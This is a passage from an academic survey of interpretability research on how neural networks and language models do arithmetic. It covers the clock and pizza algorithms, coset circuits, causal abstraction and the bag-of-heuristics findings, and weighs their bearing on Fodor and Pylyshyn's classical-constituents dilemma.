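Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds by rotating points around circles. That conclusion bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma only if the network really does add this way. If other procedures fit the same measurements equally well, a critic can reply that rotation is one of several possible descriptions, and that a symbolic description might fit as well. By the end of 2023, other researchers had proposed different procedures for very similar networks.

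### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They call the rotation procedure the clock and describe an alternative, the pizza. In both, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. The clock rotates one point by the angle of the other, so the result stays on the circle. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle.

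An ordinary twelve-hour dial, with 30 degrees to the hour, shows why the midpoint is useful. For 5 + 4, the points are at 150 and 120 degrees, and their midpoint is at 135 degrees, 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim. For 8 + 1, the points are at 240 and 30 degrees, and the midpoint is at 315 degrees, only 0.26 of the way out. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same straight line through it, and so are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 9. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. In general, the midpoint is

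cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

where w is again the angle of one step. The part in brackets is a point at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front pulls this point towards the centre and, when negative, moves it to the other side. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the change of side. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. They are also easy for an MLP to compute: one neuron receives a number, another receives its negative, and the sum of their outputs is the absolute value. The clock needs products instead, which attention can supply.

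The two procedures give a candidate answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The cosine that both formulas share equals 1 for the correct answer, so the clock gives every correct answer the same score. The pizza gives 9 a score of 0.97 for 5 + 4 but only 0.26 for 8 + 1. It does worst with numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

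This dependence on the difference between a and b distinguishes the procedures. Zhong and colleagues found it in a transformer whose attention they had fixed as uniform, but not in a standard one. When they kept only one circle in the embedding of the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with that one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

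Another test compares how small changes to each input affect the logits. In the pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so moving either point slightly has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the uniform-attention network scored 99.4% and the standard network 33.4%.

Both networks add perfectly, so they give the same answers, but their logits and embeddings clearly differ. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits, not by the exact circuit that produces it, so the name covers a family of similar computations.

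These results don't support a general claim about how networks add. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixtures of learned and uniform attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

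The choice between clock and pizza makes little difference to the dilemma, because neither procedure depends on how symbols are arranged. In the pizza procedure, the midpoint determines which two numbers went in, unless they are opposite each other on the circle, but the later steps use the midpoint's direction and never recover the numbers.

### Group representations and cosets

A dispute about rearranging cards matters more. In mathematics, a group is a set of items with an operation that combines any two of them into an item in the set. One item leaves any item it is combined with unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Every item has a partner that undoes it, and in a longer combination it makes no difference where the brackets go. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means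 carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine such items and proposed a single three-step procedure for all groups. The procedure relies on representations in the mathematical sense, which is unrelated to mental representation. A representation assigns a matrix to every item so that multiplying the matrices for two items gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, one representation assigns each number the matrix that rotates the plane by the number's angle.

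1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the entries on the diagonal. This total is largest when undoing c exactly cancels ab, that is, when c equals ab and is the right answer.

The diagonal entries of a rotation matrix add up to twice the cosine of the angle, so the procedure gives the clock's cosine scores. Rotation would then be one case of a much more general procedure.

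The evidence resembled the evidence for rotation. In a network trained on rearrangements of five cards, the diagonal totals from just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One representation assigns +1 or −1 to each rearrangement, and the other assigns a 4-by-4 matrix. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, matching the 17 entries in the two representations (1 + 16).

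Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that forms a group by itself, such as all rearrangements that leave the card in place 4 where it is. A coset is the set we get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the group. For example, if we follow each of these rearrangements with a swap of places 1 and 4, we get all the rearrangements that move the card in place 4 to place 1, so this coset corresponds to a single fact about a rearrangement.

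Their networks combine facts of this kind. For example, a neuron can test whether two successive rearrangements move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first moves that card to some place k, and the second moves the card in some place m to place 1. The card from place 5 therefore reaches place 1 exactly when k equals m. For places 1 to 5, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from k, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from m. If k is 3 and m is 2, it receives 0 + 2 = 2 and fires, which rules out the move from place 5 to place 1. If k equals m, the inputs cancel and the neuron outputs zero. It also outputs zero when k is less than m, because it replaces negative sums with zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Neurons like these, covering all 25 combinations of starting and final place, can identify any rearrangement of five cards by elimination.

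In 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most were practically constant within each coset. Stander and colleagues removed the other neurons from the five-card networks, and 126 of the 128 lost no accuracy. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the working neurons left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as the coset account requires. This test doesn't favour cosets over matrices, though, since two minus signs also cancel when matrices are multiplied. A better test replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value. If the neurons check whether two numbers cancel, this should help, because one neuron can then do the work of two. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix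 account does not predict such a fall.

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix products reported by Chughtai and colleagues, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. They also proved that a network which counts shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the diagonal totals, so the earlier measurements were largely compatible with both accounts. For these networks the coset account is better supported, because it describes individual neurons and predicted the result of an unusual intervention.

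Here the choice of reconstruction does affect the dilemma. The individual entries of a 4-by-4 matrix have no obvious meaning, so the matrix procedure has nothing that looks like constituents. But a rearrangement can also be fully described by five facts that each have a meaning, such as that the card in place 5 moves to place 1. A neuron that checks whether two such facts share a middle place also comes closer to operating on structure. A defender of the classical view could find more support in this network than in the clock. However, some neurons used different subgroups, including one with 20 members, whose cosets do not correspond to the move of any single card.

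### One scheme for the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one procedure. They model this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we are adding modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, and we know the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on for the first remainder, and 10, 23, 36 and so on for the second. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

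A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly but not identically. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, answers that differ by 8 get nearly the same score at frequency 14. If the right answer is 32, an approximate coset at that frequency contains numbers such as 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. Another frequency has a different set around 32, and when the scores are added up, the number that all the sets share gets the highest total. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks grew in the same way.

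McCracken and colleagues tested the scheme on ordinary multilayer networks and on clock and pizza transformers, with one to four layers. After they relabelled the numbers to account for frequency, neurons from all these networks looked alike. Replacing first-layer neurons with idealised single waves generally preserved accuracy, although later layers of the transformers also needed products of waves. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture based on the results for rearrangements, and McCracken and colleagues tested none of the groups in between. They also don't know why networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding use every possible frequency.

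The unification is real but somewhat easy to achieve, because an approximate coset may be a stretch of any length around the relabelled circle, and a neuron that receives a single wave will almost always fire on such a stretch. The abstract scheme also cannot predict the difference between clock and pizza that Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the two to a search method that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. On their view, clock and pizza are implementations, but not of a classical procedure. A more abstract description of a network therefore need not be a symbolic one.

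### Multiplication in the right order

A researcher can also miss a procedure by describing the data in unsuitable terms. Earlier studies of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found strength at all frequencies instead of a few, so multiplication seemed to lack the tidy structure of addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this result to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

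Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore a power of 3, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, we can add their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. Since the powers repeat every six steps, an exponent of 9 is equivalent to an exponent of 3, and 3 cubed is 27, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 − 14 = 6.

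| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave over the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The values in the last row form one cycle of a cosine wave when sorted by logarithm (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5), though they seem irregular in the order shown.

Nguyen trained a transformer of the design used by Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency in the embedding stood out, and none of the 512 neurons had most of its strength at a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by their logarithms, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons had more than 85% of their strength at one of them. Similar patterns appeared for ten primes, and in about 80% of the networks Nguyen trained modulo 113 from different random starts.

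The result is less surprising than it may sound because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplication of this kind is addition with the entries renamed. The network does not have to calculate logarithms, since its embedding can store the right point for each number. Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, and the paper reports no ablations. But it does show that failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that it is absent until one has tried the right description. A classicist might hope that another change of description would reveal symbols in the same network, which raises the question of how much freedom to redescribe we should allow.

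### Causal abstraction and its permissiveness

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network runs a given procedure. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's states can be mapped to the procedure's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A natural procedure is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. Given two circles and two stars, the procedure answers yes. If we replace its result for the left pair with the result from another problem, in which the two left shapes differed, it answers no. We then make the corresponding replacement in the network, a form of activation patching, and see whether it also answers no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion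 of such tests in which the network and the procedure agree.

It is hard to know what to replace, because a variable is rarely confined to a few dedicated neurons. Researchers usually search by computer for a rotation of the activation space, exchange some of the rotated coordinates and then rotate back. But the definition allows any reversible mapping, not just a rotation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrates what this allows with a small circuit that checks whether the left pair of shapes matches and separately computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. The circuit never checks the right pair, but that result follows from the other two. For example, if the left pair matches and the final answer is yes, the right pair must match too. If a mapping may combine states in this way, it produces a variable for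 the right pair, and the circuit then counts as running the three-step procedure. However, a researcher has to replace whole functions in the circuit to set that variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task counts as running any procedure that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have room for the procedure's steps in the right order. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and, for each possible output, have a state that leads to it. Roughly, the mapping can then compute any variable the procedure needs from the information in the layer, and can supply an altered state that makes the network give the same answer as the procedure.

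Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as one that introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi giving something to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed procedure had a single internal variable, which recorded which of the two names was repeated. Using a complicated mapping, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By contrast, rotations and similar linear mappings came close to perfect agreement in a model with 410 million parameters only after the model had learned the task.

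Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several explanations could fit the same network without such elaborate mappings. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exactly one of the two inputs is on". This function can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way, and two procedures passed every intervention test. Each fitted the network in several places. When the researchers instead looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, they found many, and each part had several possible interpretations.

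The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is the weaker challenge to the modular addition cases, because it concerns mappings that a researcher can adapt to the network, whereas Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which is linear and fixed in advance. The results of Méloux and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because similar ambiguities occur in practice, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. But their example has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Modular addition has thousands of possible inputs, each with a full set of logits, and these were enough to distinguish clock from pizza.

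### Which mappings should count

Unrestricted mappings would not help the classical side either. If any mapping is allowed, a large enough network that adds correctly also counts as writing down digits and carrying, so every such network would implement a classical system. But a classical machine would also count as running the clock algorithm, and the two sides would have nothing to disagree about. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition rules this out because it requires the same physical relation to join the parts of a complex symbol wherever the symbol occurs, and requires the parts to cause behaviour. Parts that are invented afterwards to fit a mapping meet neither requirement.

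The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This would exclude the random language models, but it is hard to justify in general. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols using both the lengths and directions of vectors, so that no linear mapping can separate the symbols. They knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues see the choice of mapping as a separate dilemma, because linear mappings may miss real structure, while unrestricted ones find structure everywhere.

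Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask what the explanation is for. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that running a program is trivial if it is defined loosely enough. If we only want to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, they argue, even a contrived mapping has some use, because we can use it to work out which changes will have which effects. Usually we also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes by the three-step procedure should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. We can expect the procedure to carry over in this way only if the mapping picks out states that the system itself uses on new inputs.

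This criterion is sensible, but it has to be demanding. Sutter and colleagues scored their mappings on examples held out of training, and the random models still passed. A mapping therefore has to carry over to different kinds of input, not just to new examples of the same kind. The clock would pass such a test only in a limited sense, because its network has no points for numbers outside the original 113.

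Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network well enough, or require it to satisfy several independent criteria. For the dilemma, we don't need to identify a single circuit, as long as every candidate that passes serious testing lacks constituents. The clock and pizza circuits lack them, but it is less clear whether the coset circuits do.

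Researchers disagree about whether larger networks will allow even this much. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer commentaries on their earlier article about language models and linguistics. In one, the philosopher Raphaël Millière suggested that they had undersold what reverse engineering could reveal about how a model solves a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect less tidy answers. They doubt that a distributed system will ever contain something that is plainly a classical linguistic algorithm, and they cite Sutter and colleagues on the danger of finding structure that isn't there. They add that we won't find neat algorithms in brains either, so we may have to accept "shades of gray".

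Even a small arithmetic network may run more than one algorithm. The transition that Zhong and colleagues observed suggests that a network can use the Clock algorithm on some of its circular embeddings and the Pizza algorithm on others. Neither algorithm would then describe the whole network, although each embedding could still have a definite one.

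## Arithmetic by many partial heuristics in language models

The clock and pizza networks learned one operation on one small set of numbers. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, so it is less likely to develop a neat procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models do short sums. They found thousands of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. They found no single method like rotation, and they call the mechanism a bag of heuristics.

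The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. A typical prompt was "226 - 68 =", which is four tokens long. The two Llama models have a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, and the other two models have one for every whole number up to 520. The answer is therefore also a single token, and the model has to produce it in one step, without written working or tools. The findings apply only to answers of this kind.

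With numbers from 0 to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions right. Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to find the components behind correct answers, so they used only problems that the model solved.

### Finding the circuit

They began with activation patching, one component at a time. For "226 - 68 =" with activations from "21 + 17 =", they measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer, 158, towards the other one, 38:

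effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

Here P is a probability before patching and P\* is the probability afterwards. Suppose patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The two fractions are 4 and 0.5, and the effect is 2.25.

In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads had large effects. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. The first MLP matters at the positions of the numbers, where it adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8. The MLPs in the second half of the model matter at the equals sign. Linear probes could accurately read the answer only at that position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so these MLPs seem to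 produce it.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all other components with averages and calculated a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. A correct answer in second place can have nearly the highest logit, so this score doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the answers right. The circuit also included every MLP in the model, so the score mainly shows how few attention heads the model needs (twenty for multiplication and six for each of the other operations).

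Nikankin and colleagues also patched the neurons of the later MLPs one at a time, ranked them by effect and kept only the top ones. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. This amounts to about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers of Llama3-8B. The sets for two operations overlapped by only about half.

### Types of heuristic neuron

To see when each neuron fires, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Many of the grids showed simple bands or stripes. To see which logits each neuron raises, they listed the number tokens that its output weights favour most. They used these patterns to define several types of heuristic by hand.

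| Type | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Operand range | One of the two numbers is in an interval | Either number is at most 100 (addition) |
| Result range | The answer is in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 (subtraction) |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is divisible by 8 (subtraction); the output favours 192, 384 and 288 |
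| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | The tens digit of the answer is 6 (addition); the output favours 164, 163 and 464 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | The output favours 0 (subtraction) |
| Several results | The answer is one of a few unrelated numbers | The answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 (division) |

Neurons that respond to the answer usually make matching answers more likely, so they affect the output directly. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't make any sensible answer more likely, and seem to supply information to later neurons.

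A program then compared every important neuron with every pattern. To check whether a neuron favours answers between 150 and 180, for instance, it took the following steps.

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. Multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the correct answer. (The program skipped this step for patterns in a single operand.)
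3. Count the problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and take the same number of problems from the top of the neuron's ranking.
4. Assign the neuron to the pattern if the two sets overlap by at least 60%.

By this test, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. Each neuron was tested against many patterns, including intervals of several lengths, eleven divisors and a large number of digit patterns, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the 60% threshold after estimating the errors by hand. They also acknowledge that the types reflect patterns people find easy to recognise.

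*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines candidate heuristics from the structure of the task before looking inside the model, instead of labelling neurons. It then measures how well each candidate predicts what the model does, including under interventions.

### The vote for 158

A simplified example shows how such weak patterns can produce an exact answer. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. The other three neurons in the table are illustrative, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of the same types. Each of the four adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its pattern.

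| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Last digit 8 (illustrative) | Tens digit 5 (illustrative) | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 (illustrative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No other number up to 1,000 gets all four votes, although each pattern alone fits dozens or hundreds of numbers. The example also shows why removing one neuron may or may not matter. Without the neuron for the tens digit, 158 still wins, but without the one for the last digit, it ties with 152 and 155. The real vote involves many more neurons, boosts of different sizes and patterns with gaps.

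The example leaves out much of the calculation, because it doesn't explain how a neuron can tell that the answer ends in 8 before the model has the answer. Detecting that the answer lies in an interval is relatively easy, since a weighted sum that rises with the first number and falls with the second gives a rough estimate of the difference. The last digit is harder, because the neuron has to combine the 6 of 226 and the 8 of 68 exactly, by subtracting modulo 10. Nikankin and colleagues document what these neurons respond to, but only outline how the neurons come to respond to it.

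### Ablations, failures and training

If the patterns are real, removing the neurons for one pattern should mostly affect problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested each pattern on 100 problems that fitted it and 100 that did not. Accuracy usually fell more on the problems that fitted, but the average fall there was only 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. They say the fall was not larger because some neurons fail to fire for problems that fit their pattern, and because several patterns support each problem, so the others make up for part of the loss.

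In a second experiment, the researchers listed the patterns that each problem and its answer fit, then removed the neurons that matched those patterns best. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons matching other patterns. A neuron that fires for answers between 150 and 180 might play no part in producing them, but this experiment showed that the neurons' labels predict which ones each problem depends on. Because it also measured whole answers, it is the strongest evidence in the study.

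The model's mistakes are less well explained. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics didn't cause the mistakes. When the model was wrong, the neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost. But if these neurons largely determine the output, this finding mostly redescribes the mistake and doesn't explain why the boost was smaller.

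Nikankin and colleagues also followed the neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published intermediate versions. They examined versions every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This differs from grokking, where a general procedure replaces memorised answers. However, the finished model solves only 4% of subtractions, so its training is weak evidence of how a more accurate model develops.

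### Later studies of arithmetic neurons

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in different forms. In Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, they identified the important neurons separately for equations, word problems and Python code, and kept those that were important for all three. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons among the top 100 to 500 per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the later MLPs' performance. Removing them did severe damage, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

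When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the neurons carry answers in a common form, but not how they calculate them, because the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same types in all three forms, though most kept some of their types.

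*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing calculation by identifying 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B on which addition heavily depends. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons help the model work out which month is six months after August. It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers patched the intermediate state from the month problem into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month.

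The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and write to periodic codes with the same interval. The outputs of a group add up to a vector whose direction indicates the sum's remainder when divided by that interval, so no neuron needs to identify the remainder alone. Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two weighted sums. In tasks with hours, weekdays and months, one weighted sum often depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps to add. For example, one neuron combines a signal for hours divisible by 5 with a signal for step counts that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. In plain addition, both weighted sums depend on both numbers.

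Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing them shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if the answer depended on the combined output of many neurons, including some that track remainders. Nikankin and colleagues would presumably have labelled these two as separate remainder heuristics, but here they work as parts of one calculation. The analysis covers one layer of one model and probably misses some neurons that matter for large numbers.

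Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose another kind of organisation, by digit place. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place. A units neuron, for example, would respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, because both add 7 and 1 in the units. They then replaced the activity of these neurons in one problem with their activity from another. If the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 are given their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the expected answer is 573, with the hundreds and tens of 578 and the units of 773. In Llama 3 8B, these replacements produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, they did so in 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

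On this view, many heuristics are fragments of digit-by-digit addition. A neuron for even answers belongs with the units, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 belongs with the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues found that the highest-ranking neurons included ones that matched digit positions in this way, though they call this part of their study preliminary. The groups are large, with about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons in one of them. They also don't handle carrying. When the researchers inserted units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the model favoured 572 over 582, so something else must carry the 1.

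Researchers still disagree about the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes it as a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise, rather than a separate yes-or-no state. Findings from Llama also may not generalise to other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied the newer Gemma4-12B with its thinking mode off, so that it too answered without written working. The activation directions that best match periodic codes accounted for only 23% of the causal effect on its answers, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

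### Is the bag one algorithm?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. The division depends partly on what one means by an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues mean a robust method, such as column addition, that works for every input. A broader definition covers any definite step-by-step procedure, including the vote among heuristics: the model encodes the two numbers, each neuron boosts certain answers when it detects its patterns, and the model adds up the boosts and chooses the answer with the highest total.

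But that description fits almost any network whose neurons feed into logits, including one that sorts photographs, so it doesn't explain arithmetic. The explanation is in the list of patterns, which covers about 2,900 classified neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues give no rule that generates the list.

The clock also works by voting, with each frequency favouring regularly spaced answers, much as a remainder neuron does. It is easier to recognise as one algorithm because a single formula with a few frequencies describes nearly all of its neurons. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the results of Feucht and colleagues make addition in Llama look somewhat more like the clock. They did not study multiplication or division, which may well rely on looser collections of patterns.

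### Heuristic neurons as production rules

A defender of the classical view can accept all of this and still argue that the neurons are symbolic rules. Many classical models of the mind are production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. A rule fires when its condition matches an expression in working memory, and usually changes what is stored there. "If the answer is between 150 and 180, raise the scores of those numbers" looks like such a rule.

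Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly allow for several rules in a classical system to be active together and to interact, and for a rule to be active in proportion to how nearly its condition is met. They note that practical expert systems often use continuously varying quantities to choose between rules. So the fact that many of the model's neurons fire at once and to different degrees doesn't distinguish it from a classical system. Neither does the fact that its rules are wired into its weights, since a classical program can be wired in too.

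The better reply is that symbolic rules rewrite parts of an expression, while heuristic neurons do not. In pencil-and-paper subtraction, when the upper digit in a column is smaller than the lower one, as with the 6 and the 8 in 226 − 68, a rule takes 1 from the next column and adds 10 to the upper digit. This rule applies to any column and any suitable digits, and it rewrites one part of the numeral for later steps to use. A heuristic neuron tests a property of a number or a pair of numbers and adds to the scores of possible answers. Some neurons pass information to later ones, but that information is another property, not an expression that a later rule could take apart. No single heuristic produces 158, and the model outputs it only because the neurons' contributions add up to the highest score.

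This does not rule out symbols altogether. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes whether a network implements a language of thought (a system of sentence-like mental symbols) from whether it implements some particular production system that people had already designed. A network could do the first without the second, so a defender of the classical view can stop comparing networks with familiar production rules and look for constituents elsewhere.

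The digits are the most promising candidates for constituents. The token for 226 has no parts, but the model recovers information about its digits, and the exchanges by Baeumel and colleagues recombine digits into new numbers, which cannot be done with the points on the clock's circles. However, largely different neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds, so the model seems to use separate machinery for 7 + 1 in the units and 7 + 1 in the tens. In written numerals, the same symbol "7" can occur in either place, and one addition rule covers both. In this respect, the model's digit codes are more like the features John-as-subject and John-as-object than like constituents. The failure to carry also counts against a complete column procedure in these neurons, though not against one spread over other components.

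Subtraction also requires some structure, because 226 − 68 and 68 − 226 have different answers and the model must track which number comes first. Llama3-8B uses different attention heads to fetch the first and second numbers. Modular addition did not require the model to track order. The patching experiments show that these heads matter, but not whether later neurons treat the two numbers as fillers of separate roles or respond only to their combination.

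The bag of heuristics is probably non-classical, but it is a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn than the clock algorithm. Because the patterns overlap, a model that can solve 226 − 68 will probably also solve 227 − 68. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee this, because the second problem depends on a somewhat different set of neurons, which may not boost the right answer enough. Llama3-8B gets 16% of its multiplications wrong, and a classical theorist would expect such gaps from a mechanism without symbol structure.

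## Numbers as points on curves in language models

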